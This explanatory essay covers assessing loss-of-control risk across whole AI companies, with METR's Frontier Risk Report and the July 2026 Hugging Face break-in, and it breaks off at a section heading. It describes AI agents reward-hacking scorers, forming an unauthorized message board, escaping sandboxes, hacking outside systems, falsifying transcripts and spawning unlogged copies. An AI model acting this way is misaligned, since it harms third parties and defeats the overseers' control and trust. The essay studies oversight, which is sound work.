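# Assessing loss-of-control risk at the level of the AI company rather than the individual model

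## Assessing an AI model and assessing the company that builds it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People can assess how dangerous a developer's work is by testing a model, the trained program that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks on a computer. They can also review the company, which means examining everything it does with its models, released or not, and the people and rules that govern that work. The choice matters particularly for the risk that a developer loses control of its own AI systems, because developers use their newest models inside the company before customers see them.

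### Model evaluations and system cards

A model evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of what one AI model can do and tends to do. Developers might test, for example, whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen or break into a server, and whether it lies under pressure or cheats on tasks it cannot finish. They usually run these tests shortly before release, and often on several snapshots of the model saved during training.

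AI companies also invite outsiders to evaluate their models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Such access is usually limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

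The results go into a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than two hundred pages long and covers seven areas, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to honesty and general ability. The two names refer to one model, which Anthropic offers to the public with stricter safeguards and to vetted users with looser ones.

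Part of the biological testing shows how a company uses test scores to make a decision. Anthropic gave the model two long virology tasks that each required a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen. It had decided in advance that 0.80 would be a notable score, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. For several of the biological tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, because a refusal is weak evidence about ability. Human experts also worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic then compared these results with two thresholds in its safety policy. It concluded that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed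 to make a novel one. The company released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

The decision is whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and says that outside testers' input also informed the launch decision. Some of the tests bear directly on control. In one group, testers gave the model a secret side task and measured how often it finished the task undetected. The model was among the most capable at this that Anthropic had tested, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

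### What a review of the whole company covers

An organization-level assessment covers the risk from everything a company does with AI, including its unreleased models, safeguards, staff and decisions. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan for periodic assessments of loss-of-control risk "for each company as an entity". Brundage and colleagues also propose assessing the whole company, with a reviewer examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance.

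That list includes hardware because a reviewer who knows how much computing power a company has, and what the company uses it for, can notice a large unannounced training run. A developer also has many models besides the one it most recently announced, including half-trained checkpoints, research prototypes, previews for partners, and versions without safeguards.

AI developers already use some of their own models inside the company, often before public release or without it. This is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

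Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. The common definition includes only systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, making training data, testing other models or maintaining the core infrastructure. If a company releases a model in March and in April uses it to rewrite the code that will train its successor, only the broader definition counts that work as internal deployment.

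The risk from a model used inside the company depends heavily on its permissions, meaning what the company authorizes it to do and access. Charnock and colleagues would ask a developer how long its models run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest asking whether the company's monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behavior, and whether anyone reviews the flags and escalates the serious ones.

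That last question is partly about staffing, because a monitor that raises five hundred flags a day is of little use to a team that can read only fifty. Security can also fall short if a company guards its public product well but leaves the stored model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, comparatively exposed. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the public product's safeguards.

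A reviewer would also want to know which named person can halt a training run or withdraw a model from internal use, what information that person sees, and whether anyone above them can overrule the decision. Serious concerns could go to oversight bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Knowing that these bodies exist is not enough to tell how a disagreement would end, so a reviewer also needs minutes, records of past decisions and interviews with staff.

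In practice, documents that assess a model overlap with documents that assess the company. Anthropic included some results of its internal monitoring in the Mythos 5.1 system card. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, the model had worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or had started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all of its models at a given date, and it uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the assessment in the latest report.

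### Loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse.

Imagine an engineer who tells an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, to finish a batch of experiments by Monday. The company's servers restart every night and cut off unfinished jobs. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, starts a second copy of itself on a machine that never restarts, and turns off the activity log there because logging slows the work. On Monday the experiments are done, and the engineer shuts down the only copy she knows about. The second copy keeps running, with a valid password and no log. An agent could do all this without malice or any aim beyond finishing the job.

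Writers disagree about whether such a small event counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed the definitions in use and found no common one. Some writers reserve the term for cases with no clear path back to human control, whereas the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues propose a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. The lowest level, "deviation", causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The engineer's stray agent is a deviation if a colleague finds it quickly, but it could become something worse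 if it spent six months altering the training data for the company's next model.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about such misbehavior into means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case. Means is what the model can do. Motive is any sign that the model tends to act against instructions. Testers look for this partly by setting up situations where misbehavior seems to go unobserved. Opportunity is what the company lets the model reach and how closely the company watches it. Model evaluations supply much of the evidence on means and motive. Opportunity depends on the company, so it can differ between two companies that have the same model.

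### One model in two companies

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, run identical copies of one model, and each gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day. In tests, the model overstepped its instructions to get the job done in one task out of 1,000, so each company should expect about ten such incidents a day. Both use the same monitor, a second AI system that catches nine out of ten incidents in the agent logs it reads. Alder's monitor reads every log, but Birch's reads only a fifth of them, because the rest come from tools that Birch's engineers built for themselves and never connected to the monitor.

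The number of incidents that a company misses each day is

missed = tasks × incident rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

For Alder this gives 10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 1 × 0.9) = 1, and for Birch it gives 10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 8.2. Over a year, Alder misses about 365 incidents and Birch about 3,000.

The agents' permissions widen the gap between the two companies. Alder's agents can write only to a scratch area, and a person reads every change before it enters the code that trains the next model. Birch's agents use the engineers' own passwords and merge their changes without review. The same test results would be accurate for both companies, but a missed incident at Alder will usually only spoil an experiment, while one at Birch could corrupt the next model or put a copy of the weights somewhere it should not be.

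The calculation still needs the figure of one in 1,000, which has to come from testing the model or from records of its use. It also assumes that the model behaves in deployment as it did in testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, so the true rate could be higher than the measured one at both companies.

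### Four kinds of outside review

Outsiders could look into a company like Birch in at least four ways, and writers on AI often use the names for them interchangeably.

Supervision is oversight by a state body with legal powers. Bank examiners, the standard example, can demand records and press for changes whether or not the bank agrees. A finding is a deficiency that they record and that the bank is expected to correct. A supervisor with similar powers over AI companies could order Birch to take the engineers' passwords away from its agents.

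In accreditation, a body that is often private compares an organization with a list of standards and grants or withholds a certificate, as happens with hospitals. The result depends on how the standards are worded. Birch would pass a standard that read "the company monitors its AI agents" but fail one that read "the company monitors all activity by its AI agents".

An audit checks claims or compliance. If Birch had announced that it monitors every agent, an auditor would examine its systems and records and report that the statement is false. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI companies, from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out material deception. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. A company can pass an audit and still pose considerable danger. If Birch announced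 that it monitors a fifth of its agents' logs, an auditor would confirm the claim, even though the other logs go unmonitored.

A risk assessment estimates how likely serious harm is, how bad it would be, and how sure anyone can be of either. It doesn't require checking a company against a prior claim or a standard, so an assessor could conclude that Birch is dangerous even if Birch has kept every promise. The company-by-company reviews in METR's plan are risk assessments.

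Real reviews mix these kinds of review. Several times in 2025 and 2026, METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself. METR was checking a company's claim, as an auditor would, and the claim was an estimate of danger. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to include both verifying a company's statements and judging its practices against standards, and they use "assessment" as the general word for all such activity. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. The term describes only access, so a supervisor, an auditor or a risk assessor could each work that way, though embedded evaluation is sometimes treated as a fifth kind of review.

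Whether to assess the model or the company became a pressing question in 2026. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues record that by September the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

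## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and what tests of finished models miss

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a model evaluation. In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on several of its models. Each exercise gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent has to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, using only that flaw. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and let some agents work for days. Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could install software, and that store could reach the internet.

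Two accounts of what followed appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own investigation, which a technical report describes in detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the messages that the agents had sent each other. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days to produce it.

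### What the agents did

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its exercises have no solution, and 198 of them had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the shared software store. On July 8 one of them left a request for help there. Others found it and replied, and the store became a message board that OpenAI had neither planned nor approved. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

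Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to compute the flags without doing the exercises. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Much of the board's activity then went into ways to fool this check. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and the agents began searching Hugging Face for records that might show how the scorer worked. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories.

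Wijk and colleagues judge that the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. Either way, the attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. An agent could have submitted a computed flag on the first day and received full marks.

Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. A few agents read the board and stayed out, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But once the attack was under way, more than nine in ten of the agents active on the board quickly joined it.

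### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, locking the agents out on July 13 and announcing an intrusion on July 16. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face acted on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On July 19, while ExploitGym runs were still going, agents broke out of their sandbox and into the research computers it ran on. In a separate run the same day, agents built on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store. They used these to regain control of the store, then gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. A security alert about unusual account activity led staff to investigate and stop the runs. On July 20 they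 found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a previous message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, responders traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for the response to the crash did not know about the board.

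California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In the suit, he calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards while misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

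OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. This reply has some merit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. METR's president also discussed the incident together with industry-wide patterns in written evidence to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But each company could still have handled the problem badly, even if several share it.

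### Causes in the model and causes in the company

OpenAI traces the agents' conduct to four tendencies: cheating to get a higher score (reward hacking), continuing with tasks that looked impossible, communicating through unauthorized channels, and taking on goals that other agents proposed. The 198 exercises that no model had solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to take part.

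These tendencies belong to the model because they would go with its weights to any other company, but OpenAI's training produced them. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that probing for hidden files and system weaknesses had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of this behavior had earned reward, which strengthened it.

Other causes were specific to the company and would not have transferred with the weights. The sandboxes shared a service that could reach the internet, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.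 It made that estimate after studying the attack in detail, so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked.

An observation in May did not reach the right people, and an alarm in June did not stop the run. Disclosure was also slow. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff described the first exploit, of May 26, at a security conference in early August, about ten weeks later.

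The evidence about OpenAI's part in the break-in is weaker than the evidence about the models' part, because most of what is publicly known about it comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues, who are outside researchers, studied what the agents did and why, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards worked, how well the company investigated and what it planned to fix. It also excluded the events of May and of July 19. Their study of the agents had limits too. They could not run the research model, and they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long.

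The transcripts themselves may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found entries falsified by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently as small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different logs, and a reviewer who had only the agents' transcripts would want to know which logs each one covers.

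The model's part and the company's part are closely connected. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that OpenAI normally puts around its models for customers could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold.

### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught this incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior and has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this conclusion. Apollo gives three reasons, which the incident supports to very different degrees.

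Apollo says that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. METR had made this point in January 2025, arguing that a powerful AI model can harm the public before release because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals, possibly even during training. METR contrasted this with cars and children's toys, for which testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to put more effort into monitoring and security.

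On this point, Apollo is clearly right about the main model. OpenAI (2026) stated in July that it was an internal research prototype never intended for public release, so there was no final version to test. METR did evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents still joined the attack, in a setting with fewer safeguards than customers get. The incident also complicates METR's advice. OpenAI was doing much what METR had recommended by testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, and the test became dangerous because the company did not contain it.

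Apollo's next reason is that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Of Apollo's reasons, this is the one the incident supports most strongly. The hundredfold difference came from changing the model's surroundings, and people made the decision of June 27. A release test would not normally examine the research sandbox or how the company handles an alarm on a Saturday.

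A final reason tests of finished models can miss risks is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested and adapt its behavior. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and behave differently afterwards. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), put the rate of such awareness at 1 to 2% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

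Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for model evaluations, but it does not explain why nobody caught this attack sooner. The agents knew they were in a test and constantly reasoned about its scorer, and this reasoning led them to Hugging Face. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records concerned the automated scorer, not human reviewers. The transcripts showed the agents' motives. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable because much of what researchers know about models that deliberately underperform on tests comes from that reasoning.

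### What a better model test could have revealed

Apollo argues against relying on tests of the final version, but model tests still have considerable advantages. They produce numbers that others can check and that a company can compare across models. OpenAI can run its new infrastructure test on every model it trains in future, whereas nobody can rerun the decision of June 27 to see whether different staff would have stopped the evaluation.

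Release is also a sensible time to make a decision, because the company can still hold the model back or add safeguards before any customer can try to misuse it. METR criticized pre-deployment testing but accepted that it can prevent many such harms, and called it likely necessary, though insufficient on its own.

A review of a company also needs tests of its models. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, and a reviewer who looked at the records in June might well have found them in order. Whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on what the model inside it can break, which people learn by testing the model.

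The timing of those tests can change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes testing a model at intervals across its life, such as when it beats the previous best results during training or gains new tools. On such a schedule, a prototype could be tested even if nobody plans to sell it. OpenAI now says it will run alignment evaluations across the full life cycle, including on models it uses only internally or to train other models.

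Earlier tests of that kind could have revealed much of the model's part in the incident. Testers could have given versions of the research model impossible exercises in a properly sealed copy of the sandbox and counted how often its agents tried to get out. This would probably have exposed the cheating and the persistence if the testers had allowed as much reasoning as the July runs did. They could also have planted messages from a made-up fellow agent to see how readily the model adopted another agent's goals.

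The message board would have been harder to anticipate because it required many agents running at once with something shared between them. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached. A test that ran one agent at a time would not have shown any of this.

No test of the model would have shown that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its cybersecurity evaluations, or that the leaders handling the outage in July did not know what one team had seen in May. Better test results would have helped only if someone had acted on them. On June 27 the responders already knew that agents in an ExploitGym run had built a message board and were using the software store to get into the network, but the run continued.

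## METR's first assessment of whole companies, February to March 2026

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on May 19, less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The report assesses the safeguards at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as the companies' models. It asks whether the AI agents these companies were using internally could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The stray second copy in the earlier example of the engineer's experiments would count as one.

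### How METR ran the pilot

The exercise piloted METR's 2025 plan to review AI companies one by one and then combine the reviews into public reports on the whole industry. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw reasoning (the text a model generates to work through a task). The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast their AI was progressing.

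METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote one public report about all four. The companies had no right to approve or block that report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval, so the pilot gave it considerably more independence. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, although companies supply model access and usage.

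METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, the headings that Delaney and colleagues use. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company can rely on weak agents, well-behaved agents or strong safeguards. The headings help readers see which of these the company is relying on.

### Means

METR ran the models on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring), four of which it had built itself. It also used eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight (*Progress Report*, 2026). The agents did best where they could easily check their progress, such as in rebuilding existing software, looking for security flaws and making programs run faster. In these areas, they finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

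In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a program without seeing its source code. METR built it with the research group Epoch AI, which reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. It calls data contamination, the possibility that a model saw the program during training, an important caveat.

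Agents did much worse at work that gave them no quick and reliable score. Redwood Research gave Opus 4.7 $5,000, an internet connection and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a San Francisco shop. The agent ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, listed them for sale, and made scheduling errors that closed the shop for three days. The shop is weaker evidence about the best agents because Andon Labs did not use the most capable model available, as Meyers (2026), who runs the law firm Akerman, points out in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings*.

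A smaller test was more directly relevant to rogue deployments. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic collected 32 strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, 16 effective and 16 ineffective. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers nonprofit, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, guessing would usually produce between 11 and 21 correct answers, so a model could have a modest ability to tell them apart and still score in that range. But the result is evidence that these models did not understand the monitoring well.

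Poor judgment matters a great deal for a rogue deployment that has to last. Suppose staying hidden takes fifty steps and any mistake exposes the agent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time stays hidden in about 8% of attempts (0.95 to the power of 50). At 99% per step, it stays hidden in about 61%. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, and real steps are not equally hard, but the example shows why a modest improvement in reliability could make long deployments much more plausible. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

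### Motive

Most of the evidence on motive concerns cheating. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, reports METR's figure that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. On a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Cheating also affects the evidence on means, because an evaluator who counted successful runs that involved cheating as real successes would overestimate what the agents can do.

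In another case, the same model was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, but the account it was supposed to use had no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only its outputs, searched online for someone offering a free AI model, and used that instead. The offense was minor, but the agent had obtained unauthorized computing resources to finish its task. The same behavior on a larger scale could produce a rogue deployment even if the agent had no hostility toward the company.

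METR also compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the company had applied it. The Hugging Face attack has since made that judgment less reassuring, because some of the July agents falsified entries in their transcripts. However, OpenAI saw no effect on the logs its monitors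 used.

The record gives examples of incidents but cannot show how often they happen. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions there and picked the most interesting ones after a quick review. Another 21 incidents came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and participating companies shared the last 2 anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mostly reflect how much it publishes. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its level, even though 7 of the incidents came from that model's own system card. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or never noticed.

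Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Meyers gives two reasons not to find this very reassuring. A company that tests for such ambitions and then uses the results in training may teach its next model to hide them, and outside researchers have no systematic access to the transcripts that companies flag. METR still leans toward thinking that the agents lack such ambitions, arguing that agents that rely on written reasoning and plan badly would probably have shown more signs of them. I expect that argument to weaken as agents get better at planning.

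### Opportunity

METR had to rely largely on the companies for evidence on opportunity. Agents typically ran with the permissions of whoever had launched them. According to Meyers, METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on what agents could do or require a person to review their actions, though one gave its agents separate login credentials with narrower access. Agents were also involved in a lot of ordinary work. Google told METR that staff used AI assistance in almost all work that involved coding, and Anthropic said AI wrote a large percentage of its code.

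The strongest safeguard METR describes is that each company's most capable model could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without putting it into text, as information about the models' architecture showed. A monitor that reads this text therefore has a good chance of seeing a complicated plan. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which matters because a model rewarded for presentable reasoning might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Meyers notes that two companies have publicly reported training on such reasoning by accident.

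One company reported that its monitors caught more than 80% of harmful behavior across a range of scenarios. METR found that monitors varied in quality and had serious weaknesses. METR researcher David Rein identified some of these weaknesses during three weeks inside Anthropic. He still expected Anthropic to catch a badly misaligned model within days or at most weeks, because doing anything substantial would take many actions, and each would give Anthropic another chance to notice.

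### Small rogue deployments and robust ones

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". It also concluded that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust, meaning that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

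Some retellings go further than METR did. 80,000 Hours, for example, describes models that can now successfully run small rogue deployments in pursuit of their own goals. METR qualified its claim with "plausibly", and its evidence on motive mostly concerns agents trying to finish a task or appear to have finished it. Some of the 44 incidents approached the severity needed to start a minimal rogue deployment.

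The reassuring half of the conclusion depends on agents lacking the means, because METR did not find that they reliably lacked motive or opportunity. It also depends on the company trying to stop them, since an agent that couldn't survive an active investigation can keep running if the company lets it, as OpenAI did after the June 27 alarm. Even a brief deployment can do damage. Meyers points out that a short-lived process is enough to corrupt data or plant a defect that surfaces later.

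### What the companies could keep out

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. That approval came after METR had prepared the private reports, so a company could apparently have read an unfavorable report and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

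The companies' lack of a veto was a weaker safeguard because it bound only those that chose to stay. If a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad private report, the published findings would have made the industry look safer than the one METR had examined. There is no sign that this happened, but the published list of four participants does not rule it out. The possibility that a company would leave may also have influenced how METR dealt with those that stayed.

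Participants could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but they could still learn more from this report than from some later work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

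METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to contest a redaction. In some cases METR itself chose to leave out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, but METR may have applied this standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, and readers cannot check this without seeing what it cut.

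METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This was partly sensible, because Anthropic had let a researcher test its monitoring from the inside and had published far more incidents than the others, so a ranking based on this evidence could have made Anthropic look worse for being open. But it also made the public report much less specific than the exercise behind it. If Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical companies with the same model and very different monitoring, had both taken part, a reader would not know which was which.

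Some differences between the four companies are important. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both required two people to approve access to model weights, and that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. It knew of no such rule at Meta. A customer, regulator or board member would learn more from facts like these about each company than from a single judgment about all four.

The assessment also had a narrow scope, which METR described as the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company, in a thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That excludes human misuse of models, theft of model weights, accidents in which an agent does damage while trying to follow its instructions, and anything customers' agents do after release. The assessment covered only four developers, so it provides little evidence about practices at xAI or the Chinese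 companies.

### What four model evaluations would have missed

Much of the evidence on means and motive could have come from evaluating the four models separately. An evaluator with access to each model could have run the benchmarks, counted the instances of cheating and set the open-ended tasks.

On opportunity, however, no benchmark score would have shown that agents usually inherited their users' permissions, that none of the four companies required human review in all cases, or that the quality of monitoring varied. Even the test with 32 strategies, which measured a model's ability, required someone who knew Anthropic's monitoring well enough to say which strategies worked. Assessing four companies together also showed that all of them gave agents broad permissions, so this is probably not one company's lapse. Secure AI Now concludes that Congress should require such assessments, even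 of companies that would rather not take part.

The evidence that only a company review can supply is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR published transcripts of incidents from its own tests, and anyone can read them and disagree with its scoring. But the public saw the companies' accounts of their permissions and monitors only in the form the companies had approved. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk, has since argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and recognize an evaluator who is too friendly. Publication would also let competitors copy safeguards that work, which they find hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons.

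The pilot's findings were also soon out of date. METR published them nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and OpenAI's agents carried out their first exploit on May 26, a week after publication. METR had designed the exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another for late 2026. Its next round of risk assessment ran from August to October, so the July attack happened between the two rounds.

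## Anthropic's risk reports and the evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic writes periodic risk reports about itself and asks METR to review them. The first, in 2025, covered two models. By August 2026 the reports covered the whole company, including a model it had not released, and METR had begun an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. OpenAI has since let outside assessors in too, on narrower terms.

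### From two models to the whole company

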